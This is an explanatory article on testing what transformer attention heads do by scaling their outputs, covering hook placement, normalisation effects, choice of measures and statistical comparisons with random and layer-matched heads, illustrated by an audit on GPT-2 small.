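# Scaling the outputs of attention heads to test what they do in a transformer

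## What it means to scale an attention head

Scaling an attention head is a way to test what the head contributes to a language model's behaviour. Modern language models are transformers, neural networks that turn a text into numbers, pass the numbers through a stack of layers and produce a score for every candidate next word. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel to gather information from earlier in the text. The experimenter multiplies one head's output by a chosen non-negative number, called the gain, then runs the model again on the same text and measures how its predictions change. A gain of 0 removes the head, a gain between 0 and 1 weakens it, a gain of 1 leaves it unchanged, and a gain above 1 strengthens it.

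The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a trained network computes its outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Training sets the weights of a language model's heads without assigning them jobs, so researchers have to infer what each head does, if it does anything that a person could describe.

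### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The list has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers still use as a test case. Each token position then carries a vector of that length, called the residual stream, through the layers. Each layer adds to this vector, so at any depth it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added.

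Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, followed by a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Before the residual stream enters each block, a normalisation layer rescales it to a standard size. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the two common versions. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which the Llama 2 models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

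Inside the attention block, each head compares the current token with itself and every earlier token, and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, called the head's attention pattern. Each position also has a value vector, and the head output is the weighted average of these vectors. In GPT-2 small, the head output is a vector of 64 numbers. Suppose the text so far is "John and Mary went to the shop. John gave the milk to". If, at the last position, a head puts nearly all its weight on "Mary", its output there is close to the value vector of "Mary".

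The outputs of a layer's heads then pass through a single matrix, the output projection, which turns them into one update to the residual stream. After the last layer, another matrix, the unembedding, converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all, and an experimenter can scale any of them.

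### The gain equation

Descriptions of the transformer usually present the output projection as one large matrix acting on all the head outputs of a layer joined end to end. In that form it is hard to see where one head stops and the next begins. Elhage and colleagues cut the matrix into blocks, one per head, and pointed out that the result is exactly a sum. Each head output goes through its own block, and the layer adds up the products. Scaling a head means putting a number in front of its term. For a layer with 12 heads:

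update = g₁W₁z₁ + g₂W₂z₂ + … + g₁₂W₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the output of the first head, W₁ is that head's block of the output projection and g₁ is its gain. In an unmodified model, every gain is 1. The layer adds the update to the residual stream, and the computation continues as usual. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) still write the residual stream of a 32-billion-parameter model as a sum of head contributions in this way.

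A toy layer with two heads and a residual stream of two numbers illustrates the effect of the gain. The first head contributes (3, 1), the second contributes (−1, 2), and only the first head's gain changes.

| Gain of first head | Term of first head | Term of second head | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (−1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) | (−1, 2) | (0.5, 2.5) |
| 1 | (3, 1) | (−1, 2) | (2, 3) |
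| 2 | (6, 2) | (−1, 2) | (5, 4) |

Scaling changes the term's length but not its direction. The second head's term stays the same because heads in the same layer do not depend on one another's outputs. Equal steps in the gain produce equal changes in the update.

This proportionality ends at the next normalisation layer. Suppose the scaled head contributes (3, 0) to the residual stream and everything else contributes (0, 4), and suppose for simplicity that normalisation rescales every vector to length 1. With a gain of 1, the next block receives (0.60, 0.80). With a gain of 2, it receives (0.83, 0.55). Doubling the head's output raises the first number by only about 40 per cent and also lowers the second. With a gain of 0, the block receives (0, 1), so removing the head strengthens the rest of the signal. Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations because neighbouring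 weights can absorb it up to a variable scaling. That is reasonable for their purpose, but the variable scaling matters in a gain experiment, which changes the sizes of vectors. Normalisation is one reason why the result at one gain is a poor guide to the result at another, and the feed-forward networks and attention patterns of later layers, which are also nonlinear, are others.

### Intervention and observation

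An easier way to study a head is to look at its attention pattern, which shows where the head gathers information. Many patterns look meaningful, such as a verb attending to its object or a pronoun to its noun. But the pattern doesn't show how large the value vectors are, what the output projection does with them, or whether later layers use the result. According to Kadem and Zheng's 2026 review of the field, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, such doubts led researchers to move from visualizing attention to experimenting on heads. They cite a 2019 finding by Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace that very different attention patterns could lead to identical predictions.

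Two heads can concentrate their attention equally but differ in how much they affect a model's predictions. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that works on tables instead of text and has three heads per layer. They gave it the task of predicting a·b + c from the three numbers and measured how concentrated each head's attention was, on a scale from 0 (all the weight in one place) to 1 (an even spread). Two heads in the first layer both scored 0.22. Removing one of them shifted the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, the largest effect of any head in the model on this task, while removing the other did almost nothing.

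Scaling a head is an intervention in which the experimenter multiplies one head's output by a constant while keeping the input text and weights the same. Any difference in the model's scores must then come from that change. A correlation observed outside an experiment may have a hidden common cause, but here the experimenter controls the whole system and can run it with and without the change. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations (2026)* makes the same distinction between information that researchers can observe in a network's internal vectors and information that the network causally uses.

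*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions to explain how much an intervention can establish. The lowest rung covers associations, such as whether a head's activity correlates with a behaviour. The middle rung covers the effects of deliberate changes, and the top rung covers what would have happened in a particular case under a change that nobody made. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on the next. The paper's running example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests. If editing an internal vector changes how often the model refuses, the experimenter can conclude that this edit changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the vector is *the* mechanism of refusal or that the edit would work on new kinds of prompt.

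When scaling a head's output changes the model's output, there is rarely any doubt that the scaling caused the change. But the change may support different descriptions of what the head does, depending on the prompts, the measure and the gains (scaling factors) that the experimenter tried. The change is also a total effect, which includes both the head's direct contribution to the logits and everything that later layers do differently because their input has changed.

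### Logits, log-probability and logit difference

Experimenters need a number to measure a change in the model's behaviour. Logits have no fixed zero point, because adding 1 to every logit leaves the model's predictions unchanged. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The log-probability of the correct token is the natural logarithm of its probability. It is 0 when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability shrinks. When the answer has several tokens, researchers add their log-probabilities. The logit difference is a simpler measure, equal to the logit of the correct token minus the logit of one chosen wrong token.

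This example reuses the sentence about the milk, with "Mary" as the correct token and "John" as the wrong one, and assumes that the vocabulary has only one other token, "the". The table gives invented logits for the untouched model and for the same model with either of two heads removed.

| | Mary | John | the | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | Log-probability of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
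| All gains at 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.84 | −0.17 |
| Head A at 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| Head B at 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | −0.41 |

The two heads matter equally when measured by log-probability, but the logit difference separates them. Head A favours "Mary" over "John", while head B raises both names, which helps the model produce a name but doesn't affect which one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the logit difference to control for effects like head B's. They note that it equals the difference between the two log-probabilities, because converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from every logit. The logit difference also suits the gain equation. Apart from the final normalisation, the logits are a linear function of the residual stream, so each head's term directly adds a definite amount to the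 logit difference. Researchers can calculate this direct contribution without changing the model, but they need the scaling experiment to measure the head's effect through later layers.

### Three questions for one experiment

To test whether a behaviour depends on a head, the experimenter compares a gain of 0, which removes the head's output, with a gain of 1, which leaves it unchanged. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) made this comparison for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, on a task in which the model sees four words and then must complete a repetition of them. The unmodified model gave the correct word an average log-probability of −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 44 per cent. Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on one half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the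 log-probability by 0.41 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third.

Testing a head at only two gains doesn't show how a behaviour changes between them. A behaviour that disappears at a gain of 0 may grow steadily as the gain increases, or it may reach its full level at 0.3 and stay flat after that. Telling these cases apart requires a series of gains. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models (2026)* adds such a series to an ordinary removal test. The study isolates the part of a head's output that depends on certain attention links, multiplies that part by eight values from 0 to 3, and checks whether the effect rises steadily.

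Testing heads one at a time can fail to show which heads produce a behaviour together, because two heads may do the same work and the model may need only one of them. Testing every combination is infeasible, since 144 heads allow about 2 × 10⁴³ patterns of on and off. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore used an optimiser to choose a set of heads jointly. Their coefficients mix in a head's contribution from another prompt instead of scaling the head's own, but the search has the same form. The optimiser selected 122 heads that carry information about the next step of a programming task. The model could still carry out that step when the researchers cut off most other heads in the upper layers from the description of that step. It also did largely as well as before when they cut off the 122 heads instead, which shows that a set of heads can be enough for a behaviour without being indispensable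 to it. Performance fell sharply only when they cut off a broader set of 250 heads.

### From pruning to fitted gates

In 2019 Michel, Levy and Neubig, in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied each head's term by a variable that could be 0 or 1, which is the gain equation restricted to two values, and used it to prune heads from trained models. In the same year Elena Voita and colleagues had an optimiser learn which heads to keep. Over the next few years, researchers studying language models began removing heads to test what particular heads do, where earlier work had removed them to shrink the model. Researchers also tried larger factors. Kadem and Zheng report that Lorenzo Basile and colleagues (2025) multiplied the contributions of heads associated with colour by 5, which filled a model's image descriptions with colour words, and by −1, which removed those words. A factor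 of −1 reverses a head's contribution, while a factor of 0 only removes it. Also in 2025, Nam, Conklin and colleagues, in *Causal Head Gating*, gave every head a gate, which is a gain between 0 and 1 that an optimiser fits while the model's weights stay frozen.

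## Placing the multiplier in the network

The multiplier must be applied to a head's output before the output projection adds the layer's heads together. After that, the layer's update is a single vector whose entries can each contain contributions from every head. Scaling some of those entries would change part of many heads' contributions instead of all of one head's.

A layer with two heads and a residual stream of two numbers can show this. For simplicity, each head outputs a single number instead of a vector of 64. Head 1 outputs 2 and head 2 outputs 1. The output projection has the row (1, 1) for head 1 and (1, −1) for head 2, so the update is 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (3, 1).

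| Intervention | Term of head 1 | Term of head 2 | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 2) | (1, −1) | (3, 1) |
| Output of head 1 set to 0 | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| First entry of the update set to 0 | (0, 2) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |

Setting the first entry of the update to 0 deletes the first of the two entries in each head's term. The result is (0, 1), which differs from what the layer would produce without head 1 and from the (2, 2) it would produce without head 2.

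The mistake is easy to make in GPT-2 small because the joined head outputs have 12 × 64 = 768 entries, as many as the update. A programmer who sets entries 129 to 192 to zero to remove the third head will get no error with either vector. The sizes may not match in other models, so *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) defines the size of a head separately rather than as the width of the residual stream divided by the number of heads.

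Researchers usually insert a gain with a hook, a function that runs whenever the model reaches a chosen component. A forward hook can change what the component returns, and a pre-hook can change what enters it. In the standard implementation of GPT-2, the attention block contains its own output projection, so a forward hook on the block runs too late to scale a single head. The gain belongs in a pre-hook on the projection. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes an intervention at this point, which zeroes the columns of the projection's input that belong to the chosen head.

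### The cost of the wrong placement

Huang found the misplaced hook while auditing existing research code and compared it with the correct one on GPT-2 small. For the four-word copying task, Huang built 200 texts from common English words that GPT-2 represents as one token each. The texts had the form "river stone green apple. river stone green", with "apple" as the correct next word. On half of the texts, Huang removed each head in turn, once with each hook, and recorded the average drop in the log-probability of the correct word.

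The two lists of 144 drops had a correlation of 0.057, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no linear relation, so the two hooks did not remove the same heads. The five heads with the largest drops under one hook were all different from the top five under the other. Two unrelated rankings of 144 heads would have no overlap in their top fives about 84 per cent of the time, so the misplaced hook did no better than chance at finding the important heads.

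Huang repeated the comparison on DistilGPT2, a smaller, 72-head model from the same family. The correlation was 0.001, and the two top-five lists again shared no heads. The exact figures may differ in other model families, but the problem will arise in any model whose output projection mixes the heads. The audit also covers the choice of measure and comparison heads, but these matter only once the hook is in the right place.

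### Tests for a correct hook

A change in the model's predictions does not confirm that a hook is correct, because a misplaced hook changes them too. Huang's tests therefore inspect the input to the output projection. They run on a small GPT-2 configuration before the experiment starts and check three things:

- The correct hook sets the chosen head's entries to zero and leaves every other entry unchanged.
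- Taking the hook away restores the original output exactly.
- The misplaced hook alters the logits while the input to the projection stays the same.

Two more checks follow from the gain equation for experiments that use gains other than 0. With a gain of 1, the model must reproduce its original logits. Raising the gain from 0 to 1 must change the update by exactly the head's own term, which the experimenter can calculate separately. In the two-head example, this change is (2, 2). A multiplier mistakenly placed on the first entry of the update would change the update by (3, 0).

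### Equivalent and non-equivalent operations

Scaling a head's block of the output projection has the same effect as scaling the head's output. If head 1 outputs 2 and its row of the projection is (1, 1), halving the output gives 1 × (1, 1) and halving the row gives 2 × (0.5, 0.5), both of which equal (1, 1). *ASGUARD* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) uses this equivalence to write fitted gains into a model's weights, so the model runs without a hook and at its original speed. *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does the same with gains that adapt a model to new subject areas. But the weights are the same for every token, so a gain that applies only at some positions still needs a hook.

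Scaling all of a head's value vectors by the same number is also equivalent to scaling its output, if no other head uses those vectors, because the output is a weighted average of them. This is no longer true when the scaling applies at a single position. In the sentence about John, Mary and the milk, scaling the value vector of "Mary" changes what the head carries from that word to every later position, while scaling the head output at "Mary" changes what the head adds at the position of "Mary" itself.

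Scaling the attention scores is different from scaling a head's output. Each score is the dot product of the query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position or an earlier one, divided by a constant. Softmax turns the scores into the weights that make up the head's attention pattern. Suppose a head attends to two tokens with scores of 2 and 0, and their value vectors are the single numbers 10 and 0.

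| Factor | Weights when the factor multiplies the scores | Output when the factor multiplies the scores | Output when the factor multiplies the head output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 0.98 and 0.02 | 9.8 | 17.6 |

Multiplying the scores controls how sharply the head concentrates its attention. A factor of 0 does not remove the head, because it still spreads its attention evenly and contributes 5.

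Some removal methods change both a head's attention scores and its output. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) uses one called undifferentiated attention, which multiplies the head's query, key, value and output matrices by the same very small number. The head's contribution almost vanishes, so the result is close to a gain of 0. Larger factors are not equivalent to gains, because the head still contributes but with a changed attention pattern. For example, multiplying all four matrices by 0.5 cuts the scores to a quarter, which flattens the pattern, and also cuts the contribution to a quarter of what the flatter pattern would give. The effect also depends on the model. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the Gemma 4 models normalise queries and keys, which would largely cancel the change in the scores.

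Scaling value vectors is also unreliable for testing a single head when heads share them. *HydraHead* (2026) describes grouped-query attention as the predominant design in modern language models. In this design, which *GQA* (2023) sets out, each head has its own queries, but a group of heads shares one set of keys and values. Each layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, has 28 heads and four sets of keys and values (*Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, 2025), so scaling one set of values changes seven heads at once. The larger Gemma 4 models also reuse the keys as values in the layers that attend to the whole text, so scaling the shared vectors would change the attention scores as well.

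When a group of heads shares keys and values, an experimenter can still scale one head's output without changing the others, because each head computes its own weighted average and passes it through its own block of the output projection.

### Models that normalise the attention update

In GPT-2 and the Llama models, each layer adds its attention update directly to the residual stream. Some newer models normalise the update first. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) write this design as x + Norm(Module(Norm(x))), where x is the residual stream and Module is the attention or feed-forward block. They name Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 as models that normalise a block's output. *LayerRoPE* (2026) adds GLM-4 9B to the list and notes that OLMo 2 normalises each block's output but not its input. Gemma 4 and the model in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) also normalise the output.

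The gain still belongs before the output projection in these models, but it no longer affects only one head. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) writes out the attention block of Gemma 2, which adds up the heads' terms and then divides the sum by its root mean square. Changing one head's gain changes this divisor, which rescales every head's term. The table applies this step to the two-head example, leaving out the learned weights of the normalisation layer.

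| Gain of head 1 | Update before normalisation | Term of head 1 after normalisation | Term of head 2 after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1.00, −1.00) |
| 1 | (3, 1) | (0.89, 0.89) | (0.45, −0.45) |
| 2 | (5, 3) | (0.97, 0.97) | (0.24, −0.24) |

Removing head 1 more than doubles head 2's term. Doubling head 1's output raises its own term by less than a tenth and nearly halves head 2's term. A change in behaviour could therefore come from head 2, even though the experimenter scaled only head 1. Scaling every head in the layer by the same positive number would hardly change the update.

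One remedy is to keep the divisor at its value from the unmodified run, which makes each head's term proportional to its gain again. This isolates the head's own contribution, whereas recalculating the divisor gives the total effect of the change on the model. Both experiments are reasonable but can give different results, so a report needs to specify whether the divisor was fixed or recalculated.

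*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) shows how much error skipping this normalisation can cause. The study splits a layer's attention update into contributions from individual heads and checks that they add up to the real update, accepting ratios between 0.90 and 1.10. For OLMo 3, which also normalises the update, the ratio was 3.05 when the calculation skipped the normalisation and 0.9999 when it included it, multiplying each contribution by the learned weights and dividing by the root mean square. The ratio for Llama 3.1 was 1.0008 without any correction.

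In some designs, each head normalises its own output, so the multiplier has to go after that normalisation and before the output projection. A positive multiplier placed before the normalisation has almost no effect, because the normalisation restores the output's original size, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the head's strength does not matter. *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) describes this normalisation in Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, where a head reads from a running summary of the text instead of comparing the current token with every earlier one.

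### Token positions and generated text

A head produces an output at every token position, so the experimenter must also choose where to apply the multiplier. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) sets a head's output to zero at all positions and measures the change in the log-probability of a reference answer. Covering all positions is a sensible default when nobody knows where in the text the head matters.

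Scaling a head's output only at the last position, where the model predicts the next word, is a narrower test and can miss a head that matters. In the sentence about the milk, suppose an early head adds a signal at the second "John" that marks the name as a repeat, and a head in a later layer carries this signal to the last position. Scaling the early head at the second "John" would change the signal, but scaling it only at the last position would not.

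The experimenter can also restrict how later layers respond. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) distinguishes two ways of removing a head. In a full ablation, everything after the head can change. In a pattern-preserving ablation, the researchers first run the unmodified model and save all its attention patterns, then remove the head and force the later heads to use the saved patterns. The second run measures how the head affects the content that later heads move, but not where they attend. If the early head's signal at "John" works by making a later head attend to "Mary", a pattern-preserving ablation will not detect it.

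Measuring log-probability takes only a single pass over the prompt and a known answer. When the model writes its own text, the experimenter has to decide whether the gain stays on for the new tokens. Park and colleagues write the gain into the weights, so it stays on throughout. *ATTENTIONSWITCH* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies its gains only while the model processes the prompt. It trains gains for a fifth of a model's heads so that the model refuses harmful requests more reliably and still answers harmless ones.

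Scaling a head's output on the prompt can influence later text because the model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens and reuses them for each new token. The scaling changes the residual stream, and with it the keys and values that later layers store. A head in the last layer has no later layers to influence, so scaling it only on the prompt can directly alter only the first generated token, which the model predicts from the prompt's last position. Later tokens change only if the first one does. Because the model reuses stored keys and values, it usually processes one new token at a time during generation. A hook meant to scale only the last position of the prompt will therefore also scale every new token unless the programmer switches it off after the prompt.

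The gain can also differ from token to token. Obidov and colleagues compute it from the head's query vector at each position, within a range of 0.2 to 5. When they used fixed gains instead, the average share of harmful requests that five models refused fell from 96.6 to 82.9 per cent. A fixed gain can therefore understate how much scaling the same number of heads can change a behaviour.

### One gain per head or one per channel

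A single gain leaves the direction of a head's output unchanged, but a separate gain for each entry, or channel, can change it. For example, multiplying the two channels of (2, 1) by 0.5 and 2 gives (1, 2), which points in a different direction.

A single gain per head tests what happens when the model gets more or less of what the head already produces. Separate gains for each channel can also change what the head produces, by suppressing one part of its output and amplifying another. They also add many more parameters. In GPT-2 Large, Yao and colleagues fit 46,080 channel gains, where one gain per head would require 720. They prove that positive channel gains keep the update within the set of vectors that the output projection could already produce, but the gains can still combine the available directions in new proportions. Their fitted gains stayed between 0.94 and 1.06, so these proportions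 changed little.

Park and colleagues' ASGuard is a larger intervention on selected heads. It trains one gain for each channel of those heads, the same at all positions, to make the model refuse harmful requests. These gains can do more damage than removing the heads. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Gemma 2 9B scored 72.2 per cent unmodified, 71.5 with the selected heads at zero and 50.3 with the trained channel gains. In the other three models that Park and colleagues tested, channel gains lowered the score by less than one point more than removal did. They did not fit a single gain for each of the same heads, so their results do not show how much of the damage in Gemma 2 came from changing the direction of the heads' outputs.

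Obidov and colleagues compared the two versions of AttentionSwitch directly by training both on the same 30 examples, half of them harmful requests and half harmless, and averaging the results over five models.

| Result on new prompts | One gain per head | One gain per channel |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 96.6% | 96.2% |
| Ordinary harmless requests answered | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| Harmless but alarming-sounding requests refused | 10.1% | 12.7% |

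The two versions refused harmful requests about equally often, but the version with one gain per head interfered less with harmless requests in all five models. This may be because one gain per head keeps the direction of the head output, or because channel gains have more freedom to overfit the 30 training examples. Obidov and colleagues compared the versions only at this training size, so their results do not distinguish between the two explanations.

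## Choosing a measure and comparison heads

After placing the multiplier correctly, the experimenter has to choose how to score the model's behaviour and which other heads to compare against. The choice of score matters because some scores stay the same even when the model's predictions change. The comparison is needed because removing almost any part of a network does some damage.

### Floors and ceilings

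The most familiar score is accuracy, the share of prompts on which the model ranks the correct answer first. Accuracy cannot show a loss on a task that the model always gets wrong, because it is already zero. In Huang's test of adding numbers from 1 to 20, for example, GPT-2 small got none of 200 sums right. The same model got 99.5 per cent right on the four-word copying task, so accuracy could fall there, but only if another word became more probable than the correct one. If removing a head cuts the probability of the correct answer, "apple", from 90 to 60 per cent, "apple" is still the top answer and accuracy stays the same.

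Log-probability can change on both tasks. It is measured here in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Losing 1 nat divides a probability by *e*, about 2.7, and losing 0.1 nats cuts it by about a tenth. The correct answer averaged −7.44 nats on arithmetic, a probability of about 0.06 per cent. On copying, the corresponding probability was about 44 per cent, which left plenty of room to measure a drop even though GPT-2 small copied correctly almost every time.

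Log-probability also has a ceiling, at 0. The table shows three invented cases with a vocabulary of two tokens. In each case, an intervention lowers the logit difference by 2.

| Logit difference | Probability of the correct token | Top answer | Loss of log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 → 4 | 99.8% → 98.2% | Right before and after | 0.02 nats |
| 1 → −1 | 73% → 27% | Right before, wrong after | 1.00 nats |
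| −4 → −6 | 1.8% → 0.2% | Wrong before and after | 1.98 nats |

Accuracy changes only when the logit difference crosses zero. Log-probability hardly changes when the probability starts near 1, a problem that Heimersheim and Nanda call saturation. Probability falls by 46 percentage points in the middle case and by less than 2 in the others.

Researchers have seen these discrepancies in real experiments, mostly with activation patching, which replaces an internal vector with one from another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) points out that a patch can halve the logit difference while flipping almost none of the model's answers. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The last token of the fact's subject stood out much more when measured by probability than by logit difference.

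Accuracy is an especially risky measure when searching for important heads. When many heads each contribute a little, only the one that happens to change the answer appears to matter. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures, which takes little extra computation once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most when the measures disagree.

### Choosing and testing on different data

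An experimenter who measures 144 heads and reports the five largest drops will find some sizeable ones even if no head matters. Suppose removing a head has no effect on average, but the small number of texts adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats to each measurement. The five largest drops would then average about 0.11 nats, but the drops for the same five heads on new texts would average about zero.

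*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) lists this error as circular analysis, or "double dipping". Ranking favours heads whose measured effects are too large by chance, so measuring those heads on the same data overstates what they do. Choosing the heads on one part of the data and testing them on another (the held-out part) avoids this problem.

Huang did this with the two halves of the copying texts, fixing the split before measuring any head. The rankings of all 144 heads on the two halves had a correlation of 0.974, so chance had little influence on the order. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) measured its ten most influential heads again on 60 texts not used in the ranking. *ObserverBench* (2026) ranked 784 heads by their attention, tested the top 32 by intervention on one set of prompts, kept eight and tested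 those on 256 new prompts.

Testing on new texts does not remove every kind of circularity. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* selected heads whose attention differs between prompts that pair a cultural item with the related group and prompts that pair it with an unrelated one. It then tested whether cutting attention links in those heads weakens the model's response to the same distinction. The paper acknowledges that this is not an independent confirmation. Cutting the links does add evidence, since a head's attention may have no effect on the output, but any quirk in how the prompts express the distinction could influence both the selection and the test. Huang's two halves also share a template, in which four words repeat, so the high correlation between them does not show that the same heads matter for copying in ordinary prose.

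Testing each head separately can also produce false positives. Researchers commonly call an effect significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning an effect at least that large would occur less than 5 per cent of the time if the head did nothing. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the expected number of false positives when nothing has an effect as the number of tests times the threshold. That is about 7 for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and 39 for a model with 784 heads.

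*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. The paper reports a similar result for the language model BERT with random weights, where some internal activity correlated "significantly" with whether film reviews were positive or negative.

The paper notes that those correlations would no longer be significant after a correction for the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second with twice that, and so on. It accepts every result up to the last one that passes. This limits the expected share of false findings among the accepted results to 5 per cent. If only one of 144 heads has a real effect, that head will usually need a p-value below about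 0.00035. Huang avoided 144 separate tests by treating the average effect of the five chosen heads as a single result.

### Random heads and heads from the same layers

Huang's five chosen heads had an average drop of 0.412 nats on the held-out texts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.353 to 0.474. The estimate is fairly precise, but only measurements of other heads can show whether a drop of this size is unusual for a head in this model.

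Removing heads at random can do considerable harm. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) tested two models on school mathematics problems in four languages, switching off 50 heads at a time. The chosen heads were those the study had identified as retrieving information from the text.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B | Accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B |
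|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 60.7% |
| 50 random heads | 13.1% | 42.0% |
| 50 retrieval heads | 4.2% | 13.1% |

In Qwen2.5, random heads account for more than half of the drop that an experimenter might otherwise attribute to retrieval. Comparing with random heads can also overturn a claim. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) examined Geneformer, a transformer that works on gene activity in cells. Removing random heads did significant harm, but removing up to 50 heads that seemed to encode how genes regulate one another did not.

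Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from GPT-2 small. Their average drop was 0.029 nats, and the middle 90 per cent of the sets fell between −0.033 and 0.113. None reached the chosen heads' 0.412, so the chosen heads have a larger effect than five random heads typically would. Huang calculated these averages from the effects of removing heads one at a time, so they do not show what happens when all five are removed together.

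The chosen heads might still stand out only because of their position. Three are in the first layer, one is in the second and one is in the last. Every later layer can use the output of early heads, so damage to those heads may spread further. A layer-matched comparison tests this by replacing each chosen head with another from the same layer. Huang drew 1,000 such sets, none containing a chosen head. The average drop was 0.051 nats, the middle 90 per cent ranged from 0.001 to 0.098, and again no set reached 0.412.

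Layer matching becomes difficult when the chosen set is large. *Thought Anchors* (2025) used layer matching to study heads that cluster in the late layers of a reasoning model. Its largest test removed 512 heads. The chosen heads made up most of some layers, so the comparison set had to include some of the chosen heads.

Huang's p-values come directly from the comparison sets:

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

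B is the number of comparison sets, and k is the number of those sets whose effect equals or exceeds that of the chosen heads. In both the random and the layer-matched comparison, none of the 1,000 sets reaches 0.412, so p is 1/1001, or about 0.001, the smallest value possible with 1,000 sets.

The number of comparison sets therefore limits how strong the evidence can be. For example, Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested 12 selections of heads in a model that reads both images and text. With 20 comparison sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. Their correction for multiple tests multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, so no selection could have passed. For two of the selections they drew 250 sets, which lowered the minimum to 0.004, and both passed with a corrected value of 0.048.

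Using only one random set is even worse. In one of Kadir and Sonntag's tests, which forces heads to attend to a chosen part of an image, individual layer-matched random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so the same chosen heads could look effective or useless depending on which set they were compared with.

Heads in the same layer can also differ in where they attend and how large their outputs are. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) matched heads within each layer on six properties, including their attention to the names in the prompt and the size of their output. On prompts with two names, the chosen heads had an effect of 1.092, while the effects of 200 matched sets ranged from −0.023 to 0.056. *ObserverBench* matched heads on attention and output size among heads in the same layer that share keys and values. Attention and output size do not depend on the result of the intervention. Matching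 heads on their measured effects instead would erase the difference under test.

### An unrelated task

A head can matter for copying because it does something that nearly every task needs. To test whether its effect is specific to copying, the experimenter also removes it during an unrelated task. Huang subtracted the drop on arithmetic from the drop on copying and called the result specificity. Removing the five chosen heads lowered the arithmetic score by about 0.27 nats, two-thirds of the drop on copying, which left a specificity of 0.139 nats.

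Random sets had an average specificity of 0.011, but they varied widely. Of the 1,000 sets, 77 reached 0.139 or more, giving a p-value of 0.078, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Huang then repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task, after committing to report the result. The chosen heads again affected copying more than the random and layer-matched sets did, with p = 0.001 for each comparison. But their specificity fell to 0.056 nats, and its p-value rose to 0.274. In GPT-2 small, the chosen heads matter more for copying than other heads do, but there is no good evidence that their effect is specific to copying.

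The result was clearer in the smaller DistilGPT2. The ranges in the table cover the middle 90 per cent of the comparison sets.

| Result | GPT-2 small, first run | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on copying | 99.5% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy on arithmetic | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Drop on copying, chosen heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
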